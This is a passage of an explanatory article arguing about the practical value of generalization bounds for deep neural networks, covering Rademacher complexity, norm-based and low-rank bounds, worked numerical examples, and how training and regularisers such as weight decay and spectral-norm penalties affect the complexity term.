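# Why generalization bounds that ignore optimisation are of limited practical use for deep networks

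## What a generalization bound says

A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from examples works on new ones. For a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), the theorem gives an upper limit on the share of new inputs it will misclassify. This limit is mainly the sum of the share of training inputs it misclassifies and a penalty, the complexity term, which grows with the richness of the set of classifiers that training could have returned. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began this line of theory, and Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson later developed Rademacher complexity, one of its standard measures of richness, according to the review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

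A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few mistakes on the training data. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and they usually have enough to fit any labels at all. They still tend to do well on new data, but many classical upper bounds on their error rate exceed 100%. Some critics see a deeper fault in the form of the bounds, arguing that the complexity term describes a whole set of networks, so training cannot lower it and the only remedy is more data.

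### Training error, test error and the class

Suppose a learner has n examples, each an input with its correct label, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The training error of a classifier is the share of these n examples that it misclassifies. Its test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. If a network mislabels 500 of its 50,000 training images and 6% of new images, its training error is 1% and the gap is five percentage points. We can count the training error, but we can't observe the test error directly because we don't have the whole distribution.

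The hypothesis class, written H, is the set of functions a learner might return. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning, gives the example of all networks of a certain architecture and size. The architecture specifies the layers and connections but not the weights, so choosing it determines the class before training starts.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

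Say that someone writes down a classifier first and only then collects n examples to try it on. Each example is like one toss of a biased coin, where heads means a mistake and the bias is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the share of heads can stray from the bias:

P( |training error − test error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

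With 50,000 examples, the two errors differ by at most 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on how the classifier works, so a rule of thumb and a network with a billion weights get the same guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the classifier to be chosen independently of the examples, but a learner picks one that does well on them. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, the same sample is then used both to fit the classifier and to estimate its error. Suppose there are ten photographs of cats and dogs, and 1,024 classifiers whose labels for all possible photographs were set by coin tosses. Each classifier has a test error of about 50%. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any particular one labels all ten photographs correctly to at most 1.3%, and the true chance is 1 in 1,024. But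 the chance that at least one of the 1,024 labels all ten correctly is about 63%. A learner that picks the classifier with the lowest training error will therefore probably find one with zero training error, even though its test error is about 50%.

### Paying for the search

The repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers every classifier in the class at the same time. For a finite class the proof takes three lines. For any one classifier, the chance of a gap larger than ε in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so for a class of |H| classifiers it is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

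gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. For the coin-tossing classifiers, the formula gives a bound of 0.73 at 95% confidence, which is consistent with the learner's gap of 0.5.

A guarantee of this sort, which holds for every function in a class at once, is called a uniform convergence bound. It follows from an inequality that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call trivial: the test error of the function the learner chooses is at most its training error plus the largest gap between test and training error anywhere in the class. A bound on that largest gap therefore applies however the learner made its choice. But it limits only the gap, not the test error itself. According to the Princeton notes, most functions in the class may do terribly on the training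 data, and the theorem then implies that they will do about as terribly on new data.

Suppose a network has one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, and is trained on n = 50,000 examples. The computer can represent at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 different networks of this architecture. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million, and dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 222, whose square root is 14.9. So the theorem guarantees that the test error exceeds the training error by no more than 1,490 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more rules nothing out and is called vacuous. The bound here is true, but it is consistent with a test error of 3% or of 90%.

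Small adjustments do not make the bound useful. At 95% confidence, the δ term adds only 3.7 to the 22.2 million, so accepting a greater risk of failure barely lowers the bound. The Princeton notes consider replacing every weight with an 8-bit number, which engineers already do to save memory. For the million-weight network, this cuts the logarithm to a quarter of its size and halves the bound to about 7.4.

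The number |H| is a property of the whole set and doesn't measure the complexity of any single function in it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Three observations send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f₁(x) = x fits them, and so does f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), which sends 0 to 9. Most people would call f₂ the more complicated function. It belongs to the class of all cubics, which has 130,321 members, but also to the class of cubics whose two leading terms are x³ − 4x². That class has 361 members, the same number as the class of straight lines that contains f₁. With 200 examples, the union bound gives 0.20 for all cubics and 0.15 for either of the small classes, so the bound for f₂ depends on which class someone declared. They must declare it before seeing the data. If they use the observations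 to choose the leading terms and then declare the small class, they have already done some of the searching, and the formula no longer applies.

### Rademacher complexity

Counting is crude. It fails outright when the weights are real numbers, since the class is then infinite, and it counts two networks as two even if they give the same answer on every input. Rademacher complexity looks at what the functions do on the sample. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the examples, F a set of functions on them, and σ₁, …, σₙ independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

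Rad(F) = average over the signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n)·(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) ]

The calculation labels the sample with random noise, finds the function in the class that agrees best with the noise, scores the agreement, and averages the score over all noise patterns. For an infinite class, the supremum (least upper bound) replaces the maximum. A class that contains a close match for every noise pattern can closely fit any labelling of the sample.

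Three points are enough to work it out by hand. Suppose the points lie on a line and the class consists of threshold classifiers, which output −1 to the left of some cut and +1 to the right of it. These classifiers can produce four patterns, +++, −++, −−+ and −−−. There are eight equally likely noise patterns. The class can match four of them exactly, for a score of 1. On the other four (++−, +−+, +−− and −+−), the best threshold gets two points right and one wrong, which scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The average is (4·1 + 4·1/3)/8 = 2/3. A class with a single function scores 0, because a fixed pattern agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees, on average. A class that can produce all eight patterns scores 1, the maximum.

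Definitions of Rademacher complexity differ slightly. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) takes the absolute value of the sum before maximising, so a class containing only the all-plus classifier has complexity 1/2 on three points instead of 0.

For the theorem, F is the set of mistake functions: for each classifier in H, the function that equals 1 on the examples it gets wrong and 0 elsewhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

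test error ≤ training error + 2·Rad(F) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The last part of the bound is the confidence term, which allows for an unlucky sample. At n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, it is 1.8 percentage points. Another version of the bound uses the complexity averaged over all possible samples and has a smaller confidence term, but *Learning To Help* (2024) notes that calculating this average requires knowing the true distribution. The theorem itself is not in dispute. Sonoda and colleagues wrote out a two-sided version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

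The random signs in the Rademacher complexity come from a step in the proof. The test error is unknown, so the proof replaces it with the error on an imaginary second sample of n fresh examples, called the ghost sample, and pairs each real example with a ghost example. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average, and a coin toss can decide each swap. The toss becomes a random sign in front of the difference between the errors on the two examples. The signed sum splits into one part for the real sample and one for the ghost sample. Each is no larger on average than the Rademacher complexity, so the average of the largest gap is at most twice that complexity. Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, the gap is likely to be close to its average. The same inequality allows the complexity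 of the actual sample to replace the average complexity.

On the three points, the mistake functions of a set of ±1 classifiers have exactly half the complexity of the classifiers, and the factor of 2 in the theorem cancels that half. The threshold class therefore adds 2/3 to the training error, before the confidence term, and the class with all eight patterns adds 1. The theorem adds 1 whenever a class of two-way classifiers can produce every possible labelling of the sample, so the bound is vacuous whether n is 3 or 50,000. Overparameterised networks can often produce every labelling, unless the class is restricted further, for example by limiting the size of the weights.

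Like the count, this complexity is a property of the set. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the fixed function matches the random signs no better than chance. So if predictors are linear in their weights, the complexity of the set of all predictors with weights within a given radius of some centre depends on the radius, but not on whether the centre is an excellent predictor or an absurd one.

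### Who can move which part

The data, the architecture and the training procedure affect different terms of the bound. The data affect all of them. The sample size n appears in the confidence term and, through the average over the sample, in the complexity, which also depends on which inputs were sampled. The architecture determines H, and therefore both the complexity and how low the training error can go. Training selects one member of H, and in the theorem as it stands, this choice affects only the training error term.

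Jiao and colleagues reach the same division by splitting the gap between a trained network's average loss on new data and the best achievable loss into three parts. The approximation error is how far the best network in the class falls short of the best achievable loss. The statistical error is the largest difference, over the whole class, between average loss on the sample and average loss on new data. The optimisation error is how far the trained network's loss on the sample exceeds the lowest loss any network in the class could reach on it. Only the optimisation error depends on the trained network, so reducing it to zero through training does not change the statistical error.

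### The argument in four steps

The case against these bounds as practical tools goes as follows.

1. The complexity term belongs to the class. A well-trained network and one with random weights get the same term if they share an architecture.
2. Training picks a member of the class and does not change the class.
3. Once the architecture is settled, only n is left to vary.
4. So the only advice anyone can draw from the bound is to collect more data.

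The closest published match to the first two steps is a classification in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020). It defines uniform convergence bounds as those whose complexity term does not depend on the function that the learner returns, and it includes Rademacher bounds in that group. The oldest bound in the group uses the VC dimension, a measure of the hypothesis class's richness. Valle-Pérez and Louis write that the algorithm affects this bound only through the choice of hypothesis class, except when regularization techniques (additions to training that limit the weights) restrict the class. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) starts from a similar observation, that taking the largest gap over all possible weights gives only vacuous guarantees for deep networks.

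How damaging the conclusion would be depends on what one wants from a bound. Ebtekar and colleagues cite three practical roles for the theory, listed by Kawaguchi and colleagues: guaranteeing the test error, guaranteeing the gap, and guiding the choice of model. The Princeton notes set aside part of this at the outset, since an experimenter can measure a network's test error on held-out data. The remaining hope, on their account, is to learn which architectures and training algorithms lead to networks that generalize. The four steps challenge the part of that hope that concerns training. The following sections test each step, beginning with how researchers calculate the complexity term for a real network.

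## How the complexity term of a deep network is calculated

Computing the Rademacher complexity of a class of deep networks from its definition requires finding the network that best fits each pattern of random signs. Nobody can carry out that search, so researchers instead prove an upper bound on the complexity that depends only on quantities that are easy to measure, such as the number of weights or the sizes of the weight matrices. The Rademacher bounds quoted for deep networks use this upper bound in place of the complexity itself.

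### Counting the weights

The oldest formulas count weights. They rest on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. According to Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, the tightest bounds of this kind have a complexity term of order

√( W·d / n )

where W is the number of weights and d is the depth, meaning the number of layers. This leaves out constants and logarithms. The term passes 1 when the number of weights times the depth exceeds the number of examples. So these bounds can be trivial for overparameterised networks, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out. The values of the weights appear nowhere in the formula.

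### Where the 1/√n comes from

Norm-based bounds replace the number of weights with their size. The simplest case is a linear predictor, which gives an input x the score w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. Its average agreement with the random signs σ₁, …, σₙ is

(1/n)·(σ₁ w·x₁ + … + σₙ w·xₙ) = w · (1/n)(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)

The best w has length M and points in the same direction as the signed sum of the inputs, so the complexity is M/n times the average length of that sum. The signs are random, so the inputs partly cancel instead of adding up to a length of as much as nB. When we square the length and average over the signs, every cross term σᵢσₖ averages to zero, leaving only the n squared input lengths, each at most B². The average length is therefore at most B√n. Multiplying by M/n gives a complexity of at most MB/√n, which does not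 depend on the number of weights.

### Peeling off the layers

A deep network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed function called the activation. This is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the network has d weight matrices W₁, …, W_d and one output, whose sign decides between two classes. Suppose also that each matrix Wᵢ has a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, of at most Mᵢ. The proof works from the output back to the input.

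1. *Remove the last layer.* The last matrix is a single row, because there is one output. As in the linear case, the best row lines up with the signed sum of the outputs of the layer below. The row contributes a factor M_d, and what remains is the length of that signed sum.
2. *Pass through the activation.* The signed sum now runs over ReLU outputs. The contraction inequality, which Golowich and colleagues take from a 1991 book by Ledoux and Talagrand, lets us drop the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot make a class much better at matching noise. The factor of 2 arises because a length is large when the sum is large in either direction, and the proof bounds the two directions separately.
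3. *Pay for the next layer.* The signed sum now contains the matrix W_{d−1}. A matrix with Frobenius norm M_{d−1} can lengthen a vector by at most that factor, so M_{d−1} comes out in front.
4. *Repeat* until only the inputs are left. Their signed average has a length of at most B/√n, as before.

Each layer has contributed its norm and a factor of 2, so

complexity ≤ 2^d · M₁·M₂·…·M_d · B / √n

In 2015, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a bound that scales in this way. The bound does not include the width of the layers, because for a given Frobenius norm the worst case puts all of a layer's weight on a single unit, so extra units do not help the class to fit noise. The bound still grows with depth, since the factor 2^d doubles with every added layer even if all the norms are 1.

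One more step is needed to get from a bound on scores to a bound on mistakes. A bound on the scores alone would be meaningless, because multiplying the last matrix by ten changes the scores but not the predictions. Dividing by the margin fixes this. The margin is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any other class or, with a single output, the output itself, counted as positive if its sign is right. For a chosen margin γ, the count of mistakes is replaced with a loss that is 1 when the margin is negative, 0 when it is above γ, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. The slope has size 1/γ, so by the contraction inequality the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times that of the scores. The training error in the bound becomes the share of training examples with a margin below γ, including those that the network gets wrong. Multiplying the last matrix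 by ten now multiplies both M_d and the margins by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

### From exponential to square-root depth

In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky removed the exponential factor by a different route. They used covering numbers, which count how many networks we need so that every member of the class behaves almost like one of them on the sample. Their bound uses the spectral norm of each matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and it scales as

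(B / (γ√n)) · s₁·s₂·…·s_d · ( r₁^(2/3) + … + r_d^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here s_j is the spectral norm of W_j, and r_j is the sum of the lengths of its rows divided by s_j. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm and is often much smaller. However, every r_j is at least 1, so the last factor is at least d^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues note that the bound becomes trivial once the depth d reaches about the cube root of n, even if the product of norms stays constant. For 60,000 examples, that is about 39 layers.

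Golowich and colleagues then showed that peeling itself need not cost 2^d. Let S be the signed sum of the network's outputs, and let λ be any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the largest S is at most

(1/λ) · ln( average of the largest exp(λS) )

The proof peels off the layers inside the exponential. Every layer still costs a factor of 2, but these factors now collect inside the logarithm, where 2^d becomes d·ln 2. Writing M for the product of all the norms, we are left with three terms: d·ln 2/λ, MB√n and λM²B²n/2. A larger λ shrinks the first and increases the third. The best compromise gives, after dividing by n,

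complexity ≤ ( √(2d·ln 2) + 1 ) · M₁·M₂·…·M_d · B / √n

For a network of 50 layers, the factor in brackets is about 9, while 2^50 is about 10^15.

The complexity term may not need to grow even with the square root of depth. Golowich and colleagues consider a network with one unit in every layer. However deep it is, it computes only a linear score, a ReLU and a rescaling, so its complexity should not depend on depth. To extend this to wider networks, they prove that if the product of the norms is bounded and the network still computes something non-trivial, then one of its early matrices must be close to a rank-one matrix, whose outputs all lie along a single line. Substituting the rank-one matrix hardly changes the network's output. The network then reduces its input to a single number at that layer, and the remaining layers compute a function of one variable, which adds little complexity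 however many layers there are.

This gives a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width, but it shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, while the other bounds shrink as 1/√n. It depends on the logarithm of M/Γ, where Γ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. It also requires the product of norms to stay bounded as networks get deeper, which Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice. For example, if every matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product is 2^d.

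### A worked example

Take a network with five layers, where each weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10. Every input has length 1, the margin is 10, and there are 60,000 training examples. Ignoring constants, the bound with the square root of depth gives

√5 · 10⁵ · 1 / (10 · √60,000) ≈ 91

Without its constants, the bound is vacuous by a factor of 91. Restoring them raises the factor for depth from 2.2 to 3.6, and the generalization theorem doubles the complexity, which brings the term to about 297.

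The other formulas require more detail about the network. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 coordinates, the first four matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, and the last is a single row. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm. Suppose also that each of the first four matrices has rows of equal Euclidean length and 25 singular values equal to 2, with the rest equal to 0. This gives the required Frobenius norm of 10.

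| Bound | What it depends on, besides n | Value, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Weight count | number of weights, depth | 18 |
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015 | Frobenius norms, margin, 2^depth | 1,306 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017 | spectral norms, row lengths, margin | 84 |
| Golowich and colleagues, with √depth | Frobenius norms, margin, √depth | 91 |
| Golowich and colleagues, size-independent | Frobenius norms, margin, M/Γ | 1,621 |

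Every value is above 1, and the crude count of weights gives the lowest. If M/Γ stayed the same, the size-independent bound would be smaller than the bound with the square root of depth only for networks of more than about 1,600 layers.

The ranking depends on the network. If the first four matrices were 25 by 25 with the same nonzero singular values, the 2017 bound would fall to 14 because there would be fewer rows to add up, while the 91 would stay the same. The weight count would give 0.46, but this network would have only 2,525 weights, far fewer than the number of examples.

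The five norms are multiplied together, so modest changes in each can greatly change the result. Halving every norm while keeping the margin at 10 would divide 91 by 32, leaving 2.9. This is why regularisers that shrink norms matter for these bounds.

### When the product of norms is unavoidable

A value of 91 might only mean that the proof is wasteful. To find out, researchers look for lower bounds on the complexity of the same class. Golowich and colleagues prove that for networks with limits M₁, …, M_d on the Frobenius norms, there are inputs and a loss for which the complexity is at least a constant times

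M₁·M₂·…·M_d · B / (γ√n)

In the example this is 41, ignoring the constant. So a better proof could remove at most the square root of depth and some constants. If we limit only the spectral norms, the lower bound gains a factor of √h, where h is the width, so spectral norms alone cannot give a bound that is independent of the network's size. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had already proved that the product of spectral norms is unavoidable when nothing else is known about the matrices.

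These results are about the worst case. For networks with more than one layer, the construction by Golowich and colleagues uses an activation that, unlike the ReLU, does not act on each unit separately. The inputs and the loss are also chosen to be difficult. Still, the example shows that the class is so rich because it contains networks whose five matrices each have rank one and line up perfectly, so that they stretch an input by a factor of 100,000. The network in the table can stretch an input by at most 160, but it has the same Frobenius norms, so the bound is the same for both. To get a smaller number, we have to describe the trained network more closely, which places it in a smaller class.

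Norm control can fail more badly than this. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir) studies a single weight matrix followed by an arbitrary fixed function with bounded slope. About R²/ε² examples are enough to bring the error down to ε when the weights form a vector of length at most R, but the number needed is exponential in R²/ε² when they form a matrix with Frobenius norm at most R. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 examples for the vector and a number whose exponent is on the order of 100 for the matrix. The smaller bounds for neural networks rely on the activation acting on each unit separately.

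### From a norm ball to the trained network

All the norm-based formulas so far apply to a norm ball, the set of networks whose norms lie within limits fixed before the data is seen. In practice, people usually train without such limits. They cannot set the limits afterwards from the trained network's norms, because the limits would then depend on the data.

We can fix this with a union bound over nested balls. Let ball k contain all networks with norm at most k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let its bound fail with probability at most δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, we use the bound for the smallest ball that contains the network.

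Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, give a version with all the constants for networks with two layers and one output. It uses the path norm κ. To compute κ, multiply the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector by the size of its outgoing weight, and add up the products. If all inputs have length 1, then

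gap ≤ 4(κ+1)/√n + 3·√( ln(2(κ+1)(κ+2)/δ) / (2n) )

For κ = 10, n = 13,007 and 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 0.44. Fixing the limit at 10 in advance would give 0.39. Allowing the ball to be chosen after training therefore raises the bound by about five percentage points, mostly because the formula rounds the norm up to the next ball.

The bound grows when the class has many separate limits. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues set two limits for every hidden unit of a two-layer network, one on its outgoing weights and one on how far its incoming weights move during training. Covering all combinations of these limits adds a term of order √(h/n), where h is the number of hidden units and n is the number of training examples. With 32,768 units and 50,000 examples, that is 0.81 before constants and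 logarithms. They suspect that the term is an artefact of their proof, and find it small next to the rest of their bound.

After the union bound, the complexity term depends on the norms that training reached. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have different complexity terms, contrary to the first step of the argument against these bounds.

### Approximately low-rank weights

The rank of the weight matrices can help describe trained networks more closely. Deep networks trained by gradient methods often end up with weight matrices that have a few large singular values and many small ones. Ledent and colleagues use this in their bounds by splitting each matrix at a singular-value threshold. The part with the large singular values has low rank, so they count the few parameters needed to describe it. The part with the small singular values has a small norm, so they use that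 norm to bound its complexity. An adjustable exponent for each layer sets the balance between the two methods, and the bound holds for all exponents at once, so one can tune them after training.

At one end of the range, the method simply counts parameters while taking rank into account. The complexity term is then of order

√( (d/n) · sum over layers of (width in + width out) · rank )

For the network in the table, this gives about 4, compared with 18 for the plain weight count. This is the lowest value so far, but it is still vacuous.

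Ledent and colleagues tested their bounds on fully connected networks trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They widened the layers from 300 to 700 units in the fully connected networks and from 100 to 1,000 in the convolutional ones. Their bounds grew more slowly with width than the others. This was a better match on MNIST, where the actual generalization gap stayed roughly constant. The strongest competitor was a plain parameter count. The plots omit constants and logarithms, as is common, so they compare growth rates but don't guarantee any error rate. Ledent and colleagues write that their bounds, like other uniform convergence results that ignore the training procedure, are vacuous for large networks unless the bound is optimised aggressively.

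Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio also published a low-rank bound in 2025, derived by peeling. It contains a constant raised to the power of the depth, and Ledent and colleagues estimate that the constant is at least 11. By that estimate, the resulting factor is more than 160,000 for five layers. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a more careful proof could remove this factor.

### Distance from the starting point

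Training starts from random weights, and in a wide network it often moves them only a little. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 64 to 32,768 hidden units. In the wider networks, the Frobenius norm of the first layer grew with width, but its distance from the starting weights shrank. Most of the norm came from the random starting weights. A bound may measure distance from any reference point chosen without using the data, so it can measure distance from the starting weights.

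Ebtekar and colleagues show that this change adds nothing to the complexity term for predictors that are linear in their weights. An activation between the layers makes the problem harder. Magen and Shamir show that if an arbitrary function follows the matrix, no bound can be independent of the network's size when the reference matrix is non-zero, even if its spectral norm is very small. However, they prove a size-independent bound for two-layer networks whose activation is smooth and acts on each unit separately. This excludes the ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

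In April 2026, Lei and Xie dropped the smoothness condition and combined distance from initialization with the path norm. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved by the size of its outgoing weight, then add up the products. A unit adds almost nothing if its incoming weights hardly move or its outgoing weight is close to zero. If a network has 262,144 hidden units with equal outgoing weights and training moves only one of them, the new path norm is 512 times smaller than the product of Frobenius norms that earlier bounds used.

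Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so older proofs could factor out the length of each unit's weight vector. This does not work when length is measured from a non-zero starting point, so Lei and Xie separate the units that moved less than some threshold from the rest. They sort the rest into shells, each twice as far from the start as the one before, and take a union over all units and shells. This part of the bound grows only logarithmically with width. A second part measures how strongly the untrained hidden layer responds to the data, and it does not grow with width under the standard random initialisation they use. They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output, which shows that their complexity bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor for the class they consider.

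To test the bound, Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 training images) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images). The widest MNIST network had more than 200 million weights, about 20,000 per training image. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, which none of the older bounds they computed did.

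This is a real advance over 91, but the networks have only two layers and the tasks are easy. Staying below 1 is also a weak standard when the two classes are of similar size, since random guessing gives an error of about 50%.

The other non-vacuous result among these bounds is for convolutional networks. *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) reports bounds below 1 on MNIST when the number of classes is small. Truong avoids the factor of 2 per layer by enlarging the function class at each activation to include the absolute value of every function in it. For the ReLU and several other common activations, the resulting bound has no separate factor for depth, but each layer still multiplies it by a matrix norm.

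## Which parts of the bound training can change

The argument against these bounds depends on the claim that training cannot lower the complexity term. This is true of only some bounds, according to whether the term is calculated from the architecture, from limits set on the weights before training, or from the trained weights.

### Bounds set by the architecture

A bound that counts weights gives every network of one architecture the same complexity term. For the million-weight network trained on 50,000 examples, that term was 14.9. Suppose the network gets 90% of the training images wrong with its initial random weights, and training reduces that error to zero. The bound on its test error then falls from 15.8 to 14.9, entirely because the training error fell. No choice of optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), learning rate (the size of each update) or stopping time can bring the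 bound below 14.9. An engineer can lower the complexity term by choosing a network with fewer weights, but that choice comes before training, so the report's claim is true for bounds that count weights.

### A norm ball fixed in advance

If a bound covers all networks whose weight matrices have norms within preset limits, its complexity term depends on those limits. The term stays the same even if training ends with norms at half the limits, because the theorem still covers every network within them. To lower the term, the designer has to choose smaller limits.

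In the earlier example of a five-layer network with a limit of 10 on each Frobenius norm, a margin of 10 and 60,000 training examples, the complexity term was 91 before constants. Limits of 3 would reduce it to 0.22, or 0.72 with the constants. However, smaller limits also lower the highest score the network can produce. For an input of length 1, that score is the product of the limits, which is 100,000 for limits of 10, 243 for limits of 3 and 7.6 for limits of 1.5. With limits of 1.5, the complexity term would be only 0.007, but no training example could reach a margin of 10. The training part of the bound, which counts examples with margins below 10, would then be 100%, so the bound would still be useless.

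The designer has to choose limits on the weight matrices that are small enough to keep the complexity term low but large enough for the network to fit the data. Training can enforce these limits by scaling down any matrix that exceeds its limit after an update. Whether a network with limits of 3 could fit a given dataset with margins of 10 is an empirical question.

### Bounds evaluated at the trained weights

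A union bound over nested norm balls lets researchers use the trained network's own norms in the bound. The complexity term grows with the product of these norms divided by the margin. Training changes both the norms and the margin, so it can change the complexity term.

To lower the term, training has to find weights that give larger margins for the same norms. Making all the weights smaller does not lower it, because the margins shrink in proportion.

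The network in the earlier example could stretch an input by a factor of at most 160, so no margin could exceed 160. If every training example had a margin of 160, the term would fall from 91 to 5.7, which is still vacuous. But other networks with the same Frobenius norms can produce scores of up to 100,000. If the data were easy enough, training could arrange the weights so that the margins were much larger and the term much smaller.

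A bound can also use more information about the trained network. In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, Wei and Ma (2020) use the training examples to measure the length of each hidden layer's output and the spectral norms of the Jacobians between layers. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in one layer's output changes a later layer's output. These Jacobians describe how the network behaves on the training examples, whereas the product of the weight matrices' norms covers the worst possible input. When the output lengths and Jacobian norms are small, the bound grows polynomially with depth instead of exponentially.

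The generalization theorem requires a class of networks that does not depend on the training examples, so the class cannot be defined by how networks behave on those examples. Wei and Ma instead put the conditions on behaviour into the loss. Their modified loss equals the original when every layer output and Jacobian is within its allowed size, and rises to 1, the maximum, as any of them grows to twice that size. The modified loss is never below the original, so a bound on it also bounds the original. The two are equal on the training examples because Wei and Ma set the allowed sizes to the largest values found there.

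This avoids the lower bounds of Golowich and colleagues, which apply when only the network's norms are known. But the main theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU, and a network that classifies every training example correctly.

Ordinary training choices affect the quantities in this bound. Wei and Ma trained a 16-layer WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch of examples. For each training image, they multiplied the size of each block's output by the size of the corresponding Jacobian, summed the products and divided by the margin. The largest of these values were far higher without batch normalization.

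### Penalising the complexity term

If training can change a term in the bound, an engineer can train the network to reduce it, usually by adding a penalty to the loss so that training balances fitting the data against keeping some quantity small.

The most common penalty is weight decay. It adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the weight matrices to the training loss, where λ is a small number chosen in advance. At each step it shrinks every weight, and therefore every singular value of each matrix, by the same proportion.

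Weight decay is closely related to fixing a norm ball. A network that minimises the loss plus the penalty has the lowest loss of any network in a ball of its own size, because a network with a lower loss and no larger norm would have a lower sum. But the size of that ball depends on the data and is unknown until training has finished. The penalty does imply a limit in advance, because a network with all its weights at zero has no penalty and a known loss, and the minimiser must do at least as well, but this limit is loose. For ten classes, λ = 0.0001 and the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), the squared norms can add up to about 46,000. With five matrices, the product of the norms could be as large as 8 billion, compared with 100,000 in the example. A bound that benefits from weight decay therefore needs the norms of the trained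 network.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise the squared spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix to make networks less sensitive to small changes in the input. Near any given input, a ReLU network acts like a single matrix whose spectral norm is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. The same product appears in the 2017 bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky.

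The spectral penalty shrinks only the largest singular value of each matrix. If a matrix has singular values 4, 3 and 0.1, a step of weight decay that shrinks each by a tenth leaves 3.6, 2.7 and 0.09, while the same step with the spectral penalty leaves 3.6, 3 and 0.1. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay can lose useful information about the input because it shrinks the matrix in all directions. Finding the largest singular value exactly would take a lot of computation, so they estimate it by multiplying a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, and one round of this per training step was enough.

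A smaller spectral norm reduces the 2017 bound by less than it reduces the product of spectral norms, because the bound also contains the sum of each matrix's row lengths divided by its spectral norm. If every spectral norm in a five-layer network halved while the row lengths and the margin stayed the same, the product would fall by a factor of 32 but the other factor would double, so the term containing both would fall by a factor of 16.

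Yoshida and Miyato compared the penalties on four combinations of network and dataset, using batches of 64 or 4,096 training images per update. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors but tend to give higher test error.

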